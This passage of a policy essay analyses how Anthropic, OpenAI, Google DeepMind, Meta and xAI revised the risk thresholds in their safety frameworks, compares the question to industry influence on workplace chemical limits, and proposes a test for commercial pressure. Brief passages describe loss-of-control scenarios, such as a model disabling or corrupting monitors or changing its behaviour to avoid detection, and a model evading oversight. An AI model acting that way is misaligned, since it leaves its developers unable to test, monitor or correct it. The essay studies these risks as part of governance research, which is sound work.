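The revision soon made a difference. In its August risk report, Anthropic concluded that its models may provide significant uplift to relevant threat actors but do not meet the new threshold, The Next Web reports. "Significant uplift" is very close to the old threshold's "significantly help". In May, Anthropic had argued that its reasons for placing earlier models below the old threshold applied equally to the new one. By August, it would have had difficulty arguing that its models were still below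 the old threshold, unless it relied on that threshold's requirement that the harm be far worse than COVID-19.

The change in wording made less practical difference than it might suggest. If a model crosses CB-2, Anthropic promises to extend its ASL-3 protections to more kinds of request and to share advice on the worst threats with policymakers. It had already done much of the first by blocking virology, toxicology and molecular design in Fable 5. Outsiders mainly lost a public finding that the models had become dangerous in a new way, and a promise to keep the wider filters on.

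Anthropic has also judged its later models to be below CB-2, including Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026. Mowshowitz agreed with that finding but doubted that such tests would warn of a sudden jump in ability. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is rated High, so both companies' newest models have stayed between the lower and higher thresholds since 2025.

### Cheap to restrain, or dangerous to release

Anthropic gave its reasons for strictness in a 2025 policy, before it had much life-science business to protect. It wrote that helping novices make weapons could greatly increase the number of people able to cause mass harm, and that there was "no clear reason to expect an offsetting improvement in defensive capabilities". It declined to set a threshold for cyberattack, partly because the same skills might help defenders. Software companies can fix a flaw in days and send the fix to every customer, while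 a vaccine against a new pathogen takes months at best, and then people have to receive it.

The claim that dangerous biological help has few legitimate uses is weaker, and Anthropic itself gives counterexamples. Scientists have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it, and they developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, from toxic parts of snake venom. The claim holds best for the last steps of making a weapon, such as preparing an agent to spread, because few drug researchers need help with them. Much of what Fable 5 refuses is ordinary science, so the filter hinders some research as well as reducing Anthropic's sales.

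Both explanations predict early strictness in biology, but they differ about nuclear weapons, where restraint loses a developer even less revenue and the possible casualties are enormous. OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons to its research list in 2025, and Anthropic's thresholds have covered only chemical and biological weapons since its 2026 rewrite. If companies were strict wherever it lost them no revenue, they would have kept their nuclear thresholds as an easy way to look responsible. Evidently, a risk category does not stay in place just because restraint loses little revenue. A category is more likely to stay if the developer also thinks its models could substantially help an attacker.

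Cost explains more about how broad the safeguards are. Anthropic could sell a flagship model that blocked nearly all biology, but it could hardly have sold one that blocked nearly all programming to stop hackers. GovAI notes that Anthropic promises to keep its ASL-3 protections for chemical and biological weapons whatever its competitors do. Companies can make that kind of promise alone when the safeguard already exists, works reasonably well and annoys a small share of users.

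Biology safeguards may come to cost Anthropic more in lost sales. The company now describes biology and medicine as the greatest opportunity for AI to do good, and it wants drug companies as customers. So far it has responded to the rising cost by narrowing its filter to block fewer health and education questions and by giving access to vetted professionals. It has not let unvetted customers use its strongest models for help with virology or molecular design.

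## Categories dropped and added at Google DeepMind and Meta

Google and Meta earn most of their money from advertising, so they face different commercial pressures from Anthropic and OpenAI. Advertisers pay to change what people want and do, and a capability threshold for persuasive AI would directly affect that business. Google DeepMind, which writes the safety framework for Google's Gemini models, added a threshold for manipulation in September 2025, but Meta still has none. If revenue decided which risks a developer tracks, we would expect neither company to have such a threshold.

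### Four versions of Google's framework

Google DeepMind published its framework in May 2024 and has revised it three times. The table gives the thresholds in shortened form.

| Domain | May 2024 | February 2025 | September 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Rents hardware and runs copies of itself | Removed | None | None |
| Weapons | Helps a non-expert make a known biological threat, or an expert develop a new one | Helps a poorly resourced actor towards a mass-casualty event | Helps actors with low to medium resources cause severe harm | Same, plus a lower level |
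| Cyberattack | Automates attacks on weakly defended targets, or lets an amateur mount severe attacks | Makes attacks on weakly defended targets drastically cheaper, or high-impact attacks ten times cheaper | Helps enough with high-impact attacks to add severe harm | Same |
| AI research | Could speed up research, for example by tripling algorithmic progress, or automate all of it cheaply | Speeds up AI progress, for example by doubling it, or automates all research at a competitive cost | Has substantially sped up AI progress, or can automate the work of any Google AI research team | Same |
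| Misaligned AI | None | Two exploratory levels | Two illustrative levels | One lower level |
| Manipulation | None | None | One exploratory level | Same |

Google DeepMind removed the autonomy threshold after less than nine months. It explained the removal in a footnote, writing that a new section on misaligned models covered most of the advanced risk and that criminals' misuse of such a model would call for only modest security and no special safeguards on use.

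The new section was a weak replacement because it covered a model's ability to notice and evade oversight, not its ability to pay for servers and spread to them. It was also exploratory, and Google DeepMind still called it "illustrative only" in September 2025.

Anthropic had demoted its own self-replication threshold in October 2024, and OpenAI moved its version to a research list in April 2025. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI thus gave up or weakened nearly the same threshold in about six months, while they were starting to sell agents. Customers don't need a coding agent that rents servers and copies itself, so a safeguard against that would have lost the developers few sales, although the timing is consistent with commercial pressure. Anthropic and Google DeepMind also gave similar reasons, saying that this ability alone did not require much stronger protection.

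In the same February 2025 revision, Google DeepMind dropped its only threshold for models that help experts develop new biological threats. Restricting that capability would have lost the company little revenue, so commercial value does not explain the change.

Google DeepMind's promise to stop has weakened in every domain. In 2024, the company wrote that if a model reached a warning level before safeguards were ready, the company "would put on hold" further deployment or development, or add other protocols. In February 2025, it wrote that a response plan "may involve" this. The September version drops the sentence and lists conditions under which the company will accept a model's risk. METR still counted Google DeepMind among eight companies with conditions for halting development.

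### Cyber thresholds and the Gemini alerts

The September 2025 revision merged two cyber thresholds into one. It dropped the tenfold cost reduction, which outsiders could have checked against test results. It also removed the only threshold aimed at cheap attacks in large numbers, although Google DeepMind had warned in 2024 that automation would let attackers target weakly defended organisations at scale. Under the current wording, a model that helped a gang extort thousands of small clinics would meet the threshold only if the company judged the attacks high-impact and the added harm severe.

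The new threshold is stricter in one respect, because it compares a model with a world without generative AI instead of with the AI tools of 2024. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) explained in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* that the company had sharpened its thresholds to identify the threats that need the most rigorous treatment.

There is little sign that Google DeepMind merged its cyber thresholds to make a product easier to release. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), one model reached neither of the February 2025 thresholds but set off the early alert for high-impact attacks. Google DeepMind kept a version of the high-impact threshold, which a company trying to escape its cyber rules would have dropped.

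A later model, Gemini 3 Pro, also reached the cyber alert in 2025, so Google DeepMind ran additional cyber tests on the next version, Gemini 3.1 Pro. That model reached the alert but not the threshold itself, according to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, an analysis by a service that monitors companies' published terms. Google DeepMind kept its cyber and weapons safeguards active for the model.

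Google DeepMind judged how close Gemini 3 Pro was to the limit by studying past high-impact attacks with specialists, estimating the cost of each step, and asking how far AI could reduce it. The method is sensible, but the framework no longer specifies how large a reduction is too large, so readers can follow the reasoning without knowing where the limit lies.

In October 2026 Google released Gemini 4 Carbon, which Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon*, introduced as the company's strongest model, with state-of-the-art cybersecurity skills. Google gave it to cyber defenders first (Constantin, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon tops AI rankings, and cyber defenders get it first*), so ordinary customers had to wait when the model's lead over its rivals was worth most. As with Claude Mythos, this is hard to reconcile with the idea that a company will not accept limits on a lucrative capability.

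It is less clear whether a threshold led to the restriction. Google DeepMind normally summarises its threshold findings in a model card, but in early November its public list, *Model cards*, had an entry for the earlier Gemini 4 Argon and none for Carbon.

### AI research thresholds moved both ways

In 2024, the lower AI research threshold was a tripling of the pace of algorithmic progress. By early 2025, it was a doubling of the pace of AI progress as a whole. On the numbers in Anthropic's example of a normal year, algorithms have to advance three times as fast for overall progress to double, so the two thresholds are the same.

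The September 2025 change mattered more. Google DeepMind removed the example of doubling and the word "can", so the threshold now applies only once a model "has been used" to speed up progress substantially. Measuring the company's own acceleration is reasonable, because nobody is likely to try harder than Google to use Gemini for AI research, whereas criminals might put more effort into getting a model to hack than its testers do. But this does not explain why Google DeepMind removed the figure, and without one Google alone decides what counts as "substantially".

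The upper threshold became easier to reach. In 2024 a model had to automate the whole research process at a fraction of the cost of human labour. Now it has to automate the work of "any team" of Google's AI researchers, which could mean a single team, at about what the team costs. In September 2025, Google DeepMind began requiring a safety case before large-scale internal use of a model at either threshold. In 2026 it limited this requirement to high-risk internal uses, which include automating AI research, where caution would slow Google's own work.

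### Earlier warnings, except for cyber

In April 2026, Google DeepMind introduced two "tracked capability levels", which call for assessment and proportionate safeguards before a model reaches a main threshold. The weapons level covers help that could lead to "significant but not severe" harm. The other covers models that might evade oversight, and it turned the lower of the two illustrative levels into a working rule. Google DeepMind must now periodically assess the risk from such models, including from internal use, and add safeguards if that risk is unacceptable.

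A GovAI researcher welcomed the new levels in *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* but found the one for evading oversight vague. The researcher also objected that Google DeepMind had not explained how significant harm differs from severe harm, and asked who can block a release. The February 2025 version, reproduced in AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025), was more specific and named three internal councils that could approve response plans.

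Google DeepMind has no tracked level for cyberattack, though it may add more levels as its analysis develops. Critics who think commercial value makes thresholds lenient would expect an early warning for weapons and none for hacking. The omission is odd because the threshold for attacks on weakly defended targets, which Google DeepMind dropped seven months earlier, would have suited the purpose. But manipulation has no tracked level either, and the level for evading oversight restricts the agents that Google uses in its own research. Google DeepMind also raised its recommended security by the same amount for weapons, cyber and manipulation.

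### What Meta changed

Meta's first framework, published in February 2025, covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. A model counted as enabling a threat only if it supplied all the abilities the threat required. For example, if an attack on a company required breaking in, moving between machines and avoiding detection, a model that was excellent at the first two but poor at the third would not have counted as enabling it.

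Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, the 2026 successor, sets lower thresholds, which makes it stricter for both hacking and weapons. A model is High if releasing it "could substantially contribute" to any threat Meta has identified, so a model that excels at two steps out of three could qualify. It is Critical if continuing to develop it could substantially contribute to a threat, or if releasing it would uniquely enable one and Meta could not reduce the risk.

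Meta also added loss of control, which it defines as when people lose, and cannot feasibly regain, the ability to direct, modify, contain or shut down an AI system. Meta tracks the failure of two controls, its ability to test a model before release and its ability to monitor the model afterwards, rather than trying to list the disasters that might follow.

| Control that fails | How it could fail |
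|---|---|
| Testing before release | AI research speeds up until new abilities appear faster than Meta can test them |
| Testing before release | A model's behaviour in tests repeatedly fails to predict its behaviour in use |
| Monitoring in use | A model disables or corrupts the monitors |
| Monitoring in use | A model adapts its behaviour to avoid detection |

Meta had no AI research category in December 2025, and this gives it one indirectly. Danger depends on how fast Meta itself tests, so a company with slow testers should reach the threshold sooner. That gives Meta a reason to test faster, but also to overrate its tests.

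Meta's framework first tests a model's cyber capabilities with simple hacking challenges, allowing ten attempts at each. A model that scores below 75% in every category counts as moderate risk or lower. This is a cautious first filter, because a model that solved each challenge on only 13% of its attempts would succeed at least once in ten tries about 75% of the time. A model that reaches 75% in any category is provisionally High, and Meta will not release it until harder tests are complete. To stay High after those tests, it must meet a demanding condition, such as taking over a realistic corporate network without setting off any alarms.

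As an example of how well its biology safeguards must work, Meta says a model must refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time on a test that includes information useful for making biological weapons, and at least 40% of the time when testers use typical tricks to get around the safeguards. Meta may demand more of stronger models, and some of the test questions may be fairly harmless. Still, if Meta were strict wherever strictness cost it little money, it would have chosen higher numbers for biology.

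Commercial considerations appear openly in one place. Meta promises to protect the weights of models rated Critical, the highest risk level, from theft only as far as is "technically feasible and commercially practicable". It does not qualify its promise for High models this way. The qualification applies to Critical models in every risk category, so it reflects the cost of security in general and not the value of any one capability. Meta's Chief AI Officer, who oversees the tests and helps to assign the risk level, also approves releases.

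### Why Google tracks manipulation and Meta does not

Google DeepMind's manipulation threshold applies to a model that can "systematically and substantially" change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm. Flynn and colleagues wrote that the threshold put into practice the company's research on how generative AI manipulates people. They did not mention advertising or the law.

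The law explains the timing better than research does. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, lists four risks that companies signing its safety chapter must always assess:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- cyberattack
- loss of control
- harmful manipulation

Google agreed to sign at the end of that month and added a category called harmful manipulation less than two months later. xAI, which also signed the safety chapter, tested Grok 4.20 for harmful manipulation in April 2026. OpenAI, another signatory, had dropped persuasion in 2025 but covered harmful manipulation a year later in the framework it wrote for legal purposes. Meta refused to sign and has no category for harmful manipulation.

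This pattern also makes Google look more similar to OpenAI. The GovAI researcher notes that Anthropic and OpenAI have separate documents for their legal duties, while Google DeepMind appears to have only one framework. The same legal duty may have led Google to put manipulation in its main framework and OpenAI to put it in its secondary one, even if Google is no more worried about manipulation than OpenAI is.

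Meta gives a reason that would exclude most manipulation. Its framework covers only outcomes that are plausible, catastrophic, impossible with existing tools, and either immediate or irreversible. Meta leaves gradual harms to its other safety and integrity processes. But loss of control also fits these criteria awkwardly, since Meta concedes that nobody can foresee when the harm would arrive. Meta solved that problem by treating the failure of a control as the outcome. It could have done something similar for manipulation, for example by tracking the loss of its ability to detect fake accounts.

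Meta does track manipulation used for fraud. One of its cyber threats is fraud on a massive scale, and the abilities it looks for include running tens of thousands of realistic social media accounts. Political propagandists would want the same ability, but Meta would count their use of it only if it led to mass casualties or large financial losses. Meta's interest in advertising could explain that limit, but so could the fact that stolen money is easier to measure than changed votes.

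California's Senate Bill 53 helps explain Meta's other choice. The law's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model evading the control of its developer or user, but does not include manipulation. Meta, which has to comply with the law, likewise added loss of control but not manipulation. It also promised to give authorities summaries of its assessments of the risk from internal use, as the law requires. Meta went further than the law required by tying loss of control to automated AI research.

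Legal duties can lead a company to list a category while leaving it free to word the threshold. Google's manipulation threshold applies to changes that happen "over the course of interactions with the model". Read literally, this covers a chatbot that persuades someone in conversation but not a model that writes advertisements for millions of people who never interact with it. This is the only misuse threshold that Google DeepMind calls exploratory. Google DeepMind argues against costly security for such models partly because it expects society to develop defences, and it cites "substantial costs to innovation", much as it does for cyberattack. An advertising company could adopt this policy without changing how it sells advertisements.

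## What the cases share, and what else could explain them

If commercial value makes companies lenient, their decisions should tend to be lenient on coding, agents, hacking and AI research, and strict on weapons. The table sorts eighteen decisions from 2025 and 2026 by domain. A decision is "looser" if it let the company proceed with fewer safeguards than its earlier text, or the plain reading of its rule, would have required, and "stricter" if it required more. The commercial stake is a rough judgement of what restraint would have cost the company.

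| Domain | Decision | Where leniency could enter | Direction | Commercial stake | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | OpenAI rewrites its thresholds, 2025 | Wording and safeguards | Stricter | High, close to coding | A capable model might get round OpenAI's controls |
| Cyber | Google DeepMind merges two thresholds, 2025 | Wording | Mostly looser | Moderate | Focus on the threats that need most rigour |
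| Cyber | OpenAI rates GPT-5.3-Codex High, 2026 | Judging the model | Stricter | High, coding sales | Could not rule it out |
| Cyber | OpenAI omits misalignment safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex, 2026 | Safeguards | Looser | High, its own research | The model lacked long-range autonomy |
| Cyber | Anthropic restricts Mythos Preview, 2026 | Outside the framework | Stricter | High, flagship sales | The model could find security flaws by itself |
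| Cyber | OpenAI rates Astra Critical, 2026 | Judging the model | Stricter | High, flagship sales | Astra broke into well-protected software unaided |
| Cyber | OpenAI releases Astra two days later | Safeguards | Unclear | High, flagship launch | The safeguards were sufficient |
| AI research | OpenAI creates a self-improvement category, 2025 | Wording and safeguards | Looser | High, agents and its own research | Self-improvement is a distinct danger |
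| AI research | Google DeepMind rewords both thresholds, 2025 | Wording | Unclear | High, its own research | Focus on the threats that need most rigour |
| AI research | Anthropic revises its threshold three times, 2026 | Wording | Looser | High, its own research | Detect the start of runaway self-improvement |
| Loss of control | xAI releases Grok Code Fast 1 above its honesty limit, 2025 | Judging the model | Looser | High, coding sales | Few people would use it as a general assistant |
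| Loss of control | Meta adds the category, 2026 | Choice of categories | Stricter | Unclear | Testing or monitoring could fail |
| Manipulation | OpenAI drops persuasion, 2025 | Choice of categories | Looser | Moderate, chatbot sales | Did not fit the criteria |
| Manipulation | Google DeepMind adds a threshold, 2025 | Choice of categories | Stricter | High, advertising | Put its research on manipulation into practice |
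| Weapons | Anthropic and OpenAI switch on biological safeguards, 2025 | Judging the model | Stricter | Low | Could not rule out help to novices |
| Weapons | Anthropic excludes more insiders from ASL-3, 2025 | Safeguards | Looser | High, flagship launch | Insiders add little to this risk |
| Weapons | OpenAI stops tracking nuclear weapons, 2025 | Choice of categories | Looser | None | Nobody can study them properly outside classified settings |
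| Weapons | Anthropic rewrites its higher threshold, 2026 | Wording | Mostly looser | Low but rising | Clarify the original intention |

Domain alone does not separate the stricter decisions from the looser ones. Hacking skill is close to coding, the most lucrative use of these models, yet four of the seven cyber decisions were stricter and only two were looser. Three of the four weapons decisions were looser, although restraint in that domain loses few sales. Only in AI research do the decisions lean the way critics expect, since two were looser and one moved both ways.

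The cases sort better by the kind of decision the company was making. When companies judged whether a particular model had crossed a threshold, they were strict in three cases out of four, with xAI the exception. When they rewrote a threshold, they loosened it in four cases out of six. None of their three decisions about safeguards alone was stricter. Publicity may explain some of this, since a model's rating makes news, while few people compare a threshold's old and new wording.

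Companies also accepted limits on their customers more readily than limits on themselves. The restrictions on Mythos, Astra and biology turned paying users away. But the safeguards that OpenAI left out for GPT-5.3-Codex would have applied to its own staff, as would the safeguards attached to a lower AI research threshold at Anthropic. OpenAI departed from this pattern after the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, when it twice stopped training its most capable models and began paying for constant monitoring.

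The stated reasons reveal little about motive, because companies almost never mention money. They also tend to call changes clarifications. Anthropic used the word for changes to its AI research threshold in April 2026 and its higher biological threshold in May, and OpenAI said it had clarified the rule that GPT-5.3-Codex appeared to break. Each time, the new reading made the rule easier for the company to satisfy.

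Nine of the eighteen decisions were looser, but this is not an estimate of how often companies loosen their rules, because critics drew attention to most of these decisions. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) provides a better basis for an estimate. It traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions of safety frameworks and found that 75% of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. If three-quarters of the changes to cyber thresholds were weakenings, that would therefore only match the usual rate.

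Zhu's 75% covers commitments of every kind, including promises about disclosure and governance, and he did not sort them by risk category or revenue. He also counted a commitment as weakened if it became stricter in one respect and looser in another. A Claude model did the first round of coding and Zhu reviewed about a third of it, so no second person independently checked the judgements.

He found that companies' own accounts failed to identify 70% of the weakenings but only 52% of the strengthenings. If companies were just forgetting to mention changes, the two rates would be about the same, so companies may prefer not to draw attention to bad news. A company would have that preference whatever its reason for loosening its rules, including a good one.

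### Smaller harm

In *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks*, the Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, set out many of the reasons developers give for their choices. The Forum reserves safety frameworks for risks that are severe, credible, fast or irreversible, and greater than those existing tools already pose.

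A company that followed these criteria would be more relaxed about hacking than about pandemics, and it would not change its thresholds when a capability began to sell. This explanation fits Anthropic's choice to set thresholds for biological weapons but not for cyberattacks.

If thresholds followed the size of the harm, the one for AI research should be among the most cautious, given how seriously OpenAI and Google DeepMind describe the danger. But Anthropic has raised its AI research threshold three times in 2026.

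OpenAI dropped its nuclear weapons category despite the enormous worst case, which looks like another counterexample. The Forum's condition about existing tools explains the decision, because a chatbot adds little for someone who cannot obtain fissile material. But relying on that condition makes the explanation hard to refute, because a company could justify a wide range of thresholds by adjusting its estimate of how much a model adds.

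### Benefits to defenders and ordinary users

Many dangerous capabilities are also useful. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of biological research, which can speed up drug discovery but also make weapons easier to build. A company that weighed benefits honestly would accept more risk from capabilities with many legitimate uses. It would also try to give access to people who will use them well, even if a general release would earn more.

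In 2026, Anthropic and Google gave their strongest hacking models to defenders first. If commercial pressure were the only influence, one would expect them to sell the models to everyone immediately. The restricted releases are therefore good evidence that benefits to defenders influenced the decisions, though companies can also charge vetted customers high prices.

Usefulness and revenue usually rise together, so the informative cases are those in which a safeguard would not have affected customers. One is GPT-5.3-Codex, where the disputed safeguards applied only to OpenAI's own use of the model. To defend omitting them by the benefits, OpenAI would have to argue that slowing its own research harms the public. That may be true, but OpenAI also has a commercial interest in faster research.

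In biology, by contrast, Anthropic launched Fable 5 with nearly all questions blocked, including ordinary ones about health, despite the benefits to patients and researchers. Its fear of a pandemic may have outweighed those benefits. Anyone who thinks benefits explain the loose rules for coding still has to explain why they counted for so little in biology at that launch.

### Poor measurement

Developers can test a model's hacking ability by asking it to break into a computer, but they have no comparable test of whether it could take over AI research. The Frontier Model Forum says that the dangers of autonomous behaviour "lack established assessment frameworks" and that estimates of risk from frontier AI are mostly qualitative. We should expect thresholds to be vague and often revised wherever the tests are poor, and those for AI research have been both.

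Poor measurement alone cannot explain whether a company decides strictly or leniently when it is unsure, because honest uncertainty should produce errors in both directions. With GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI decided doubtful questions strictly where that restricted customers and leniently where a strict decision would have restricted its own staff. Anthropic likewise treats doubt more cautiously at its lower biological threshold than at its AI research threshold.

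The persuasion case also helps distinguish between the explanations. OpenAI was already publishing persuasion ratings, so a lack of tests was not the obstacle. Commercial value is not a much better explanation, because no known model was near the threshold. OpenAI may have thought the harm too small for its framework.

### The cost of any pause

If companies are lenient because delaying a flagship model is costly, their leniency should appear in every domain, mainly when a launch is near and the rule could delay it.

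This fits several decisions that the value of a capability cannot explain. Anthropic narrowed its biological security standard eight days before it had to meet the standard, and OpenAI decided what its Critical level required in the weeks before Astra went on sale. Holden Karnofsky's account of the pressure inside Anthropic covers weapons as well as AI research. The Frontier Model Forum makes the argument more generally, warning that fixed standards "could handicap development if other actors proceed with less stringent safeguards".

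Two kinds of decision remain unexplained. OpenAI's omission for GPT-5.3-Codex did not save it a launch delay, and Anthropic raised its AI research threshold again in April and July 2026, after dropping its promise to pause. The value of AI research to the companies that do it better explains both, although a badly worded rule and a sincere correction remain possible explanations.

Anthropic's May 2026 revision of its higher biological threshold is harder to classify. It also came after the promise to pause was dropped. Anthropic had begun courting drug companies by then, so the revision could reflect the growing commercial value of biology, or the company may have been restoring the meaning it intended in 2025.

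### How researchers tested limits on workplace chemicals

Scientists have already had a similar argument about limits on chemicals in factory air. The American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists (ACGIH), a voluntary professional body and not a government agency, publishes "threshold limit values" for airborne chemicals. Each is meant to be a concentration that nearly all workers can breathe day after day without harm. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration twice turned nearly the whole list into law, and many other countries adopted it.

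These limits resemble AI capability thresholds in that experts presented them as judgements about safety, while the industries subject to them held much of the evidence. Critics suspected that the committee had set the limits at levels industry could already meet. *But They Are Not Thresholds* (Roach and Rappaport, 1990) tested this suspicion using the studies the committee had cited.

Roach and Rappaport began with the 1976 edition of the committee's published justifications. It covered 488 chemicals, and for 225 of them the committee had relied at least partly on human experience. They tracked down 80% of the published studies of people and discarded those that lacked a reliable measure of exposure, illness or the number of people involved. This left 158 groups of people exposed to 70 substances. Half the groups had no more than about ten members.

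They then tested two explanations for the limits. If a limit marks a safe level, few people below it should be affected, and the share affected should climb as exposure rises above it. If a limit instead reflects existing practice, it should be close to the concentrations that researchers had measured in the cited studies. Roach and Rappaport repeated the analysis with the 1986 edition, this time using only groups at or below the limit. They used r² to measure how closely two quantities move together, on a scale from 0 for no relation to 1 for a perfect one.

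| Finding | 1976 edition | 1986 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Substances with usable data | 70 | 29 |
| Groups of people | 158 | 72 |
| r² between exposure, as a multiple of the limit, and the share of people affected | 0.005 | 0.17 |
| r² between the limit and the exposures in the cited studies | 0.26 | 0.61 |
| People affected at or below the limit | 17% | 14% |

In both editions, the limits followed existing exposures much more closely than they followed illness. A typical limit fell within a factor of two of the average exposure in the studies cited for it. Some limits plainly conflicted with the evidence cited for them. The committee set the limit for chlorine dioxide at 0.1 parts per million to prevent irritation and possible bronchitis, but the study it cited had found slight bronchitis in 7 of 12 workers who breathed less than that.

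The correlation between limits and existing exposures is weaker evidence of industry influence than it looks. Factories tend to control a very poisonous chemical more tightly than a mild one, and a committee that cared only about health would also set a lower limit for the more poisonous one. Limits and exposures would therefore be correlated to some extent even without industry influence.

That objection does not explain why so many people were affected below the limits, which is the more damaging finding. The 17% understates how common this was, because a large part of the total comes from one study of 1,182 workers exposed to the explosive tetryl, of whom only 4% were affected. Without that study, the figure is 27%. But many of the effects were mild, such as irritation of the eyes or throat.

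Roach and Rappaport called the committee's considerations other than health "a matter of conjecture". They thought the committee had probably chosen levels that seemed realistic and attainable, and they quoted a former chairman who had warned against large safety margins that led to wasteful engineering. A committee could reason that way without being corrupt. Roach and Rappaport's method could show that something besides health had shaped the limits, but not whether it was pressure from companies or a sincere regard for what factories could afford.

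### Evidence of influence, and the replies

Castleman and Ziem (1988), in *Corporate Influence on Threshold Limit Values*, looked for direct evidence of that influence in the 1986 justifications for the limits. They found that unpublished communications from companies had been important for 104 substances, more than a sixth of the list. For 15 of these, the committee had cited nothing else. When they tried to obtain the unpublished material, they found written copies of far less than half of it.

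Castleman and Ziem also found that staff of two chemical companies, Dow and DuPont, had taken primary responsibility for drafting limits on their own employers' products. A long-serving committee member complained in 1975 that industry representatives often recommended limits far above the levels that prompted action in their own plants. This is strong evidence that companies had the opportunity to influence the limits. However, Castleman and Ziem acknowledged that they had to judge which communications had been important, and they did not check whether limits drafted by company staff were less strict than other limits.

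ACGIH insisted that both sets of critics were inaccurate, according to *Occupational Exposure Limits* (2011), a chapter in the International Labour Organization's Encyclopaedia. The chapter does not settle who was right, but it acknowledges that experts had traditionally considered it infeasible, for engineering or economic reasons, to set limits low enough to protect the most sensitive workers.

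The toxicologist Dennis Paustenbach defended the committee in a 1990 editorial, which Hamilton (1996), in *ACGIH*, quoted during an online discussion. Paustenbach argued that early members were so devoted to preventing disease that people would now think them zealots, and that they had invited criticism by publishing more than 50 papers on their methods. This is a reasonable answer to a charge of bad faith, but it does not explain why workers fell ill at exposures below the limits.

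Criticism may have changed the committee's behaviour. Rappaport (1993), in *Threshold limit values, permissible exposure limits, and feasibility*, examined 27 substances whose limits the committee planned to change. Up to 1988, reductions in their limits were typically by a factor of 2 to 2.5. Between 1989 and 1991, the typical reduction was by a factor of 7.5. The committee seemed to have become more aggressive only about substances that cause cancer.

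Castleman and Ziem (1994), in *American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists*, were unconvinced that ACGIH had reformed. They reported that it had removed citations to unpublished company data without reviewing the limits that had depended on them. For 85% of the substances whose justifications ACGIH revised in 1991, nobody had scrutinised the limit in the previous five years. The revisions had made company influence harder to see without undoing its effects, so a test of AI companies should examine what their thresholds require as well as how well they explain them.

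### A matching test for AI thresholds

Roach and Rappaport compared chemical exposure limits with illness and with existing factory exposures. A researcher could similarly compare an AI threshold with the harm that a model just below it could do, and with the ability of the company's best model when it wrote the threshold. Nobody can yet measure that harm. A company that always set its thresholds slightly above its newest model's ability could sell each product without extra safeguards, just as a factory can keep operating unchanged under a limit that matches its current exposures.

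But for AI, that comparison would also flag honest companies, because the European Union's code of practice requires signatories to have a threshold above their newest model. The timing and direction of changes are more informative. A test could have five steps.

1. Collect every version of every framework and list each threshold in each revision, including those that stayed the same. Zhu's collection already has 43 versions from twelve developers.
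2. Ask several people to judge each threshold as looser, stricter, unchanged or mixed compared with the previous version. They should not know the company or the date, though the wording will reveal the domain.
3. Estimate the cost of restraint at the time, with sales to customers and the company's own use of the capability in separate columns.
4. Record how near the company's best model was, using its published tests. A model that set off an early alert, or that the company could not confidently place below the threshold, would count as near.
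5. Compare the changes, allowing for the general tendency of frameworks to weaken.

Each explanation predicts a different result.

| Explanation | When companies should loosen their thresholds most |
|---|---|
| Commercial value of the capability | When the capability sells well or speeds up the company's research, and a model is near the threshold |
| Cost of any pause | When a model is near a threshold that could delay a launch, whatever the domain |
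| Smaller harm | When new evidence lowers the estimate of harm, however much the capability earns |
| Benefits to users | When legitimate uses grow, including those that earn little |
| Poor measurement | At no particular time, with changes in both directions where tests are weak |

The distance to a threshold matters because a company gains little by loosening one that no model will reach for years. Loosening a threshold that models are close to reaching would not prove commercial pressure, since people often discover that a rule is badly worded only when they have to apply it. But honest corrections should be just as common for capabilities that earn nothing. Commercial pressure would be a more likely explanation if approaching a threshold led companies to loosen it much more often for lucrative capabilities than for others.

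The decisions in the first table allow a very rough test. Seven involved a model near or over the threshold for a valuable ability, leaving out Mythos because Anthropic had no cyber threshold. Companies were looser in four of these and stricter in two, and the direction was unclear in one. In the three weapons decisions with a model near a threshold, they were looser in two and stricter in one. The proportions are close, which favours the cost of any pause as an explanation over the value of the capability. But changing the verdict on a single weapons decision would reverse that comparison, so the test illustrates the method but can't decide between the explanations.

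### What stands in the way

There are too few companies for firm statistics. Zhu found only seven developers with more than one labelled version of a framework, and eight of the nineteen revisions were Anthropic's. A single revision may change a dozen thresholds, but the same people make those changes for the same reasons, so the changes are not independent evidence. Zhu could not distinguish an eight-point difference between two styles of announcement from chance, because he had only eight revisions to compare.

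Coding every revision would solve the problem of critics choosing the cases, but only for the text of the frameworks. Decisions about particular models are harder to list. If a company judges a model to be below a threshold and publishes little about it, there is nothing for critics to dispute or researchers to code. Framework text can also change without notice. Zhu found nine files that developers had replaced with altered versions under the same label or at the same address.

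Judging how near a model was to a threshold depends on test results that companies can choose not to publish, and OpenAI's abandoned Low and Medium ratings show how easily that information can disappear. ACGIH similarly refused to give Castleman and Ziem its committee minutes, but they could consult old files that government employees had kept, whereas nobody outside an AI company holds such an archive.

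Estimating the commercial stake is not much easier, because the companies' accounts have gaps. The worst gap is in AI research, where commercial pressure currently looks most plausible.

The most serious problem is that no common scale of strictness exists. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) comes closest by scoring twelve companies against 65 criteria. For example, it gives OpenAI 25% for outside validation of its accounts of risk, because OpenAI requires only an internal group to approve them. But a high score shows that a company manages risk well on paper, and a company with excellent procedures could still set its thresholds too high. The definition of severe harm also varies. The Frontier Model Forum mentions economic damage in the tens of billions of dollars, while OpenAI's framework refers to hundreds of billions.

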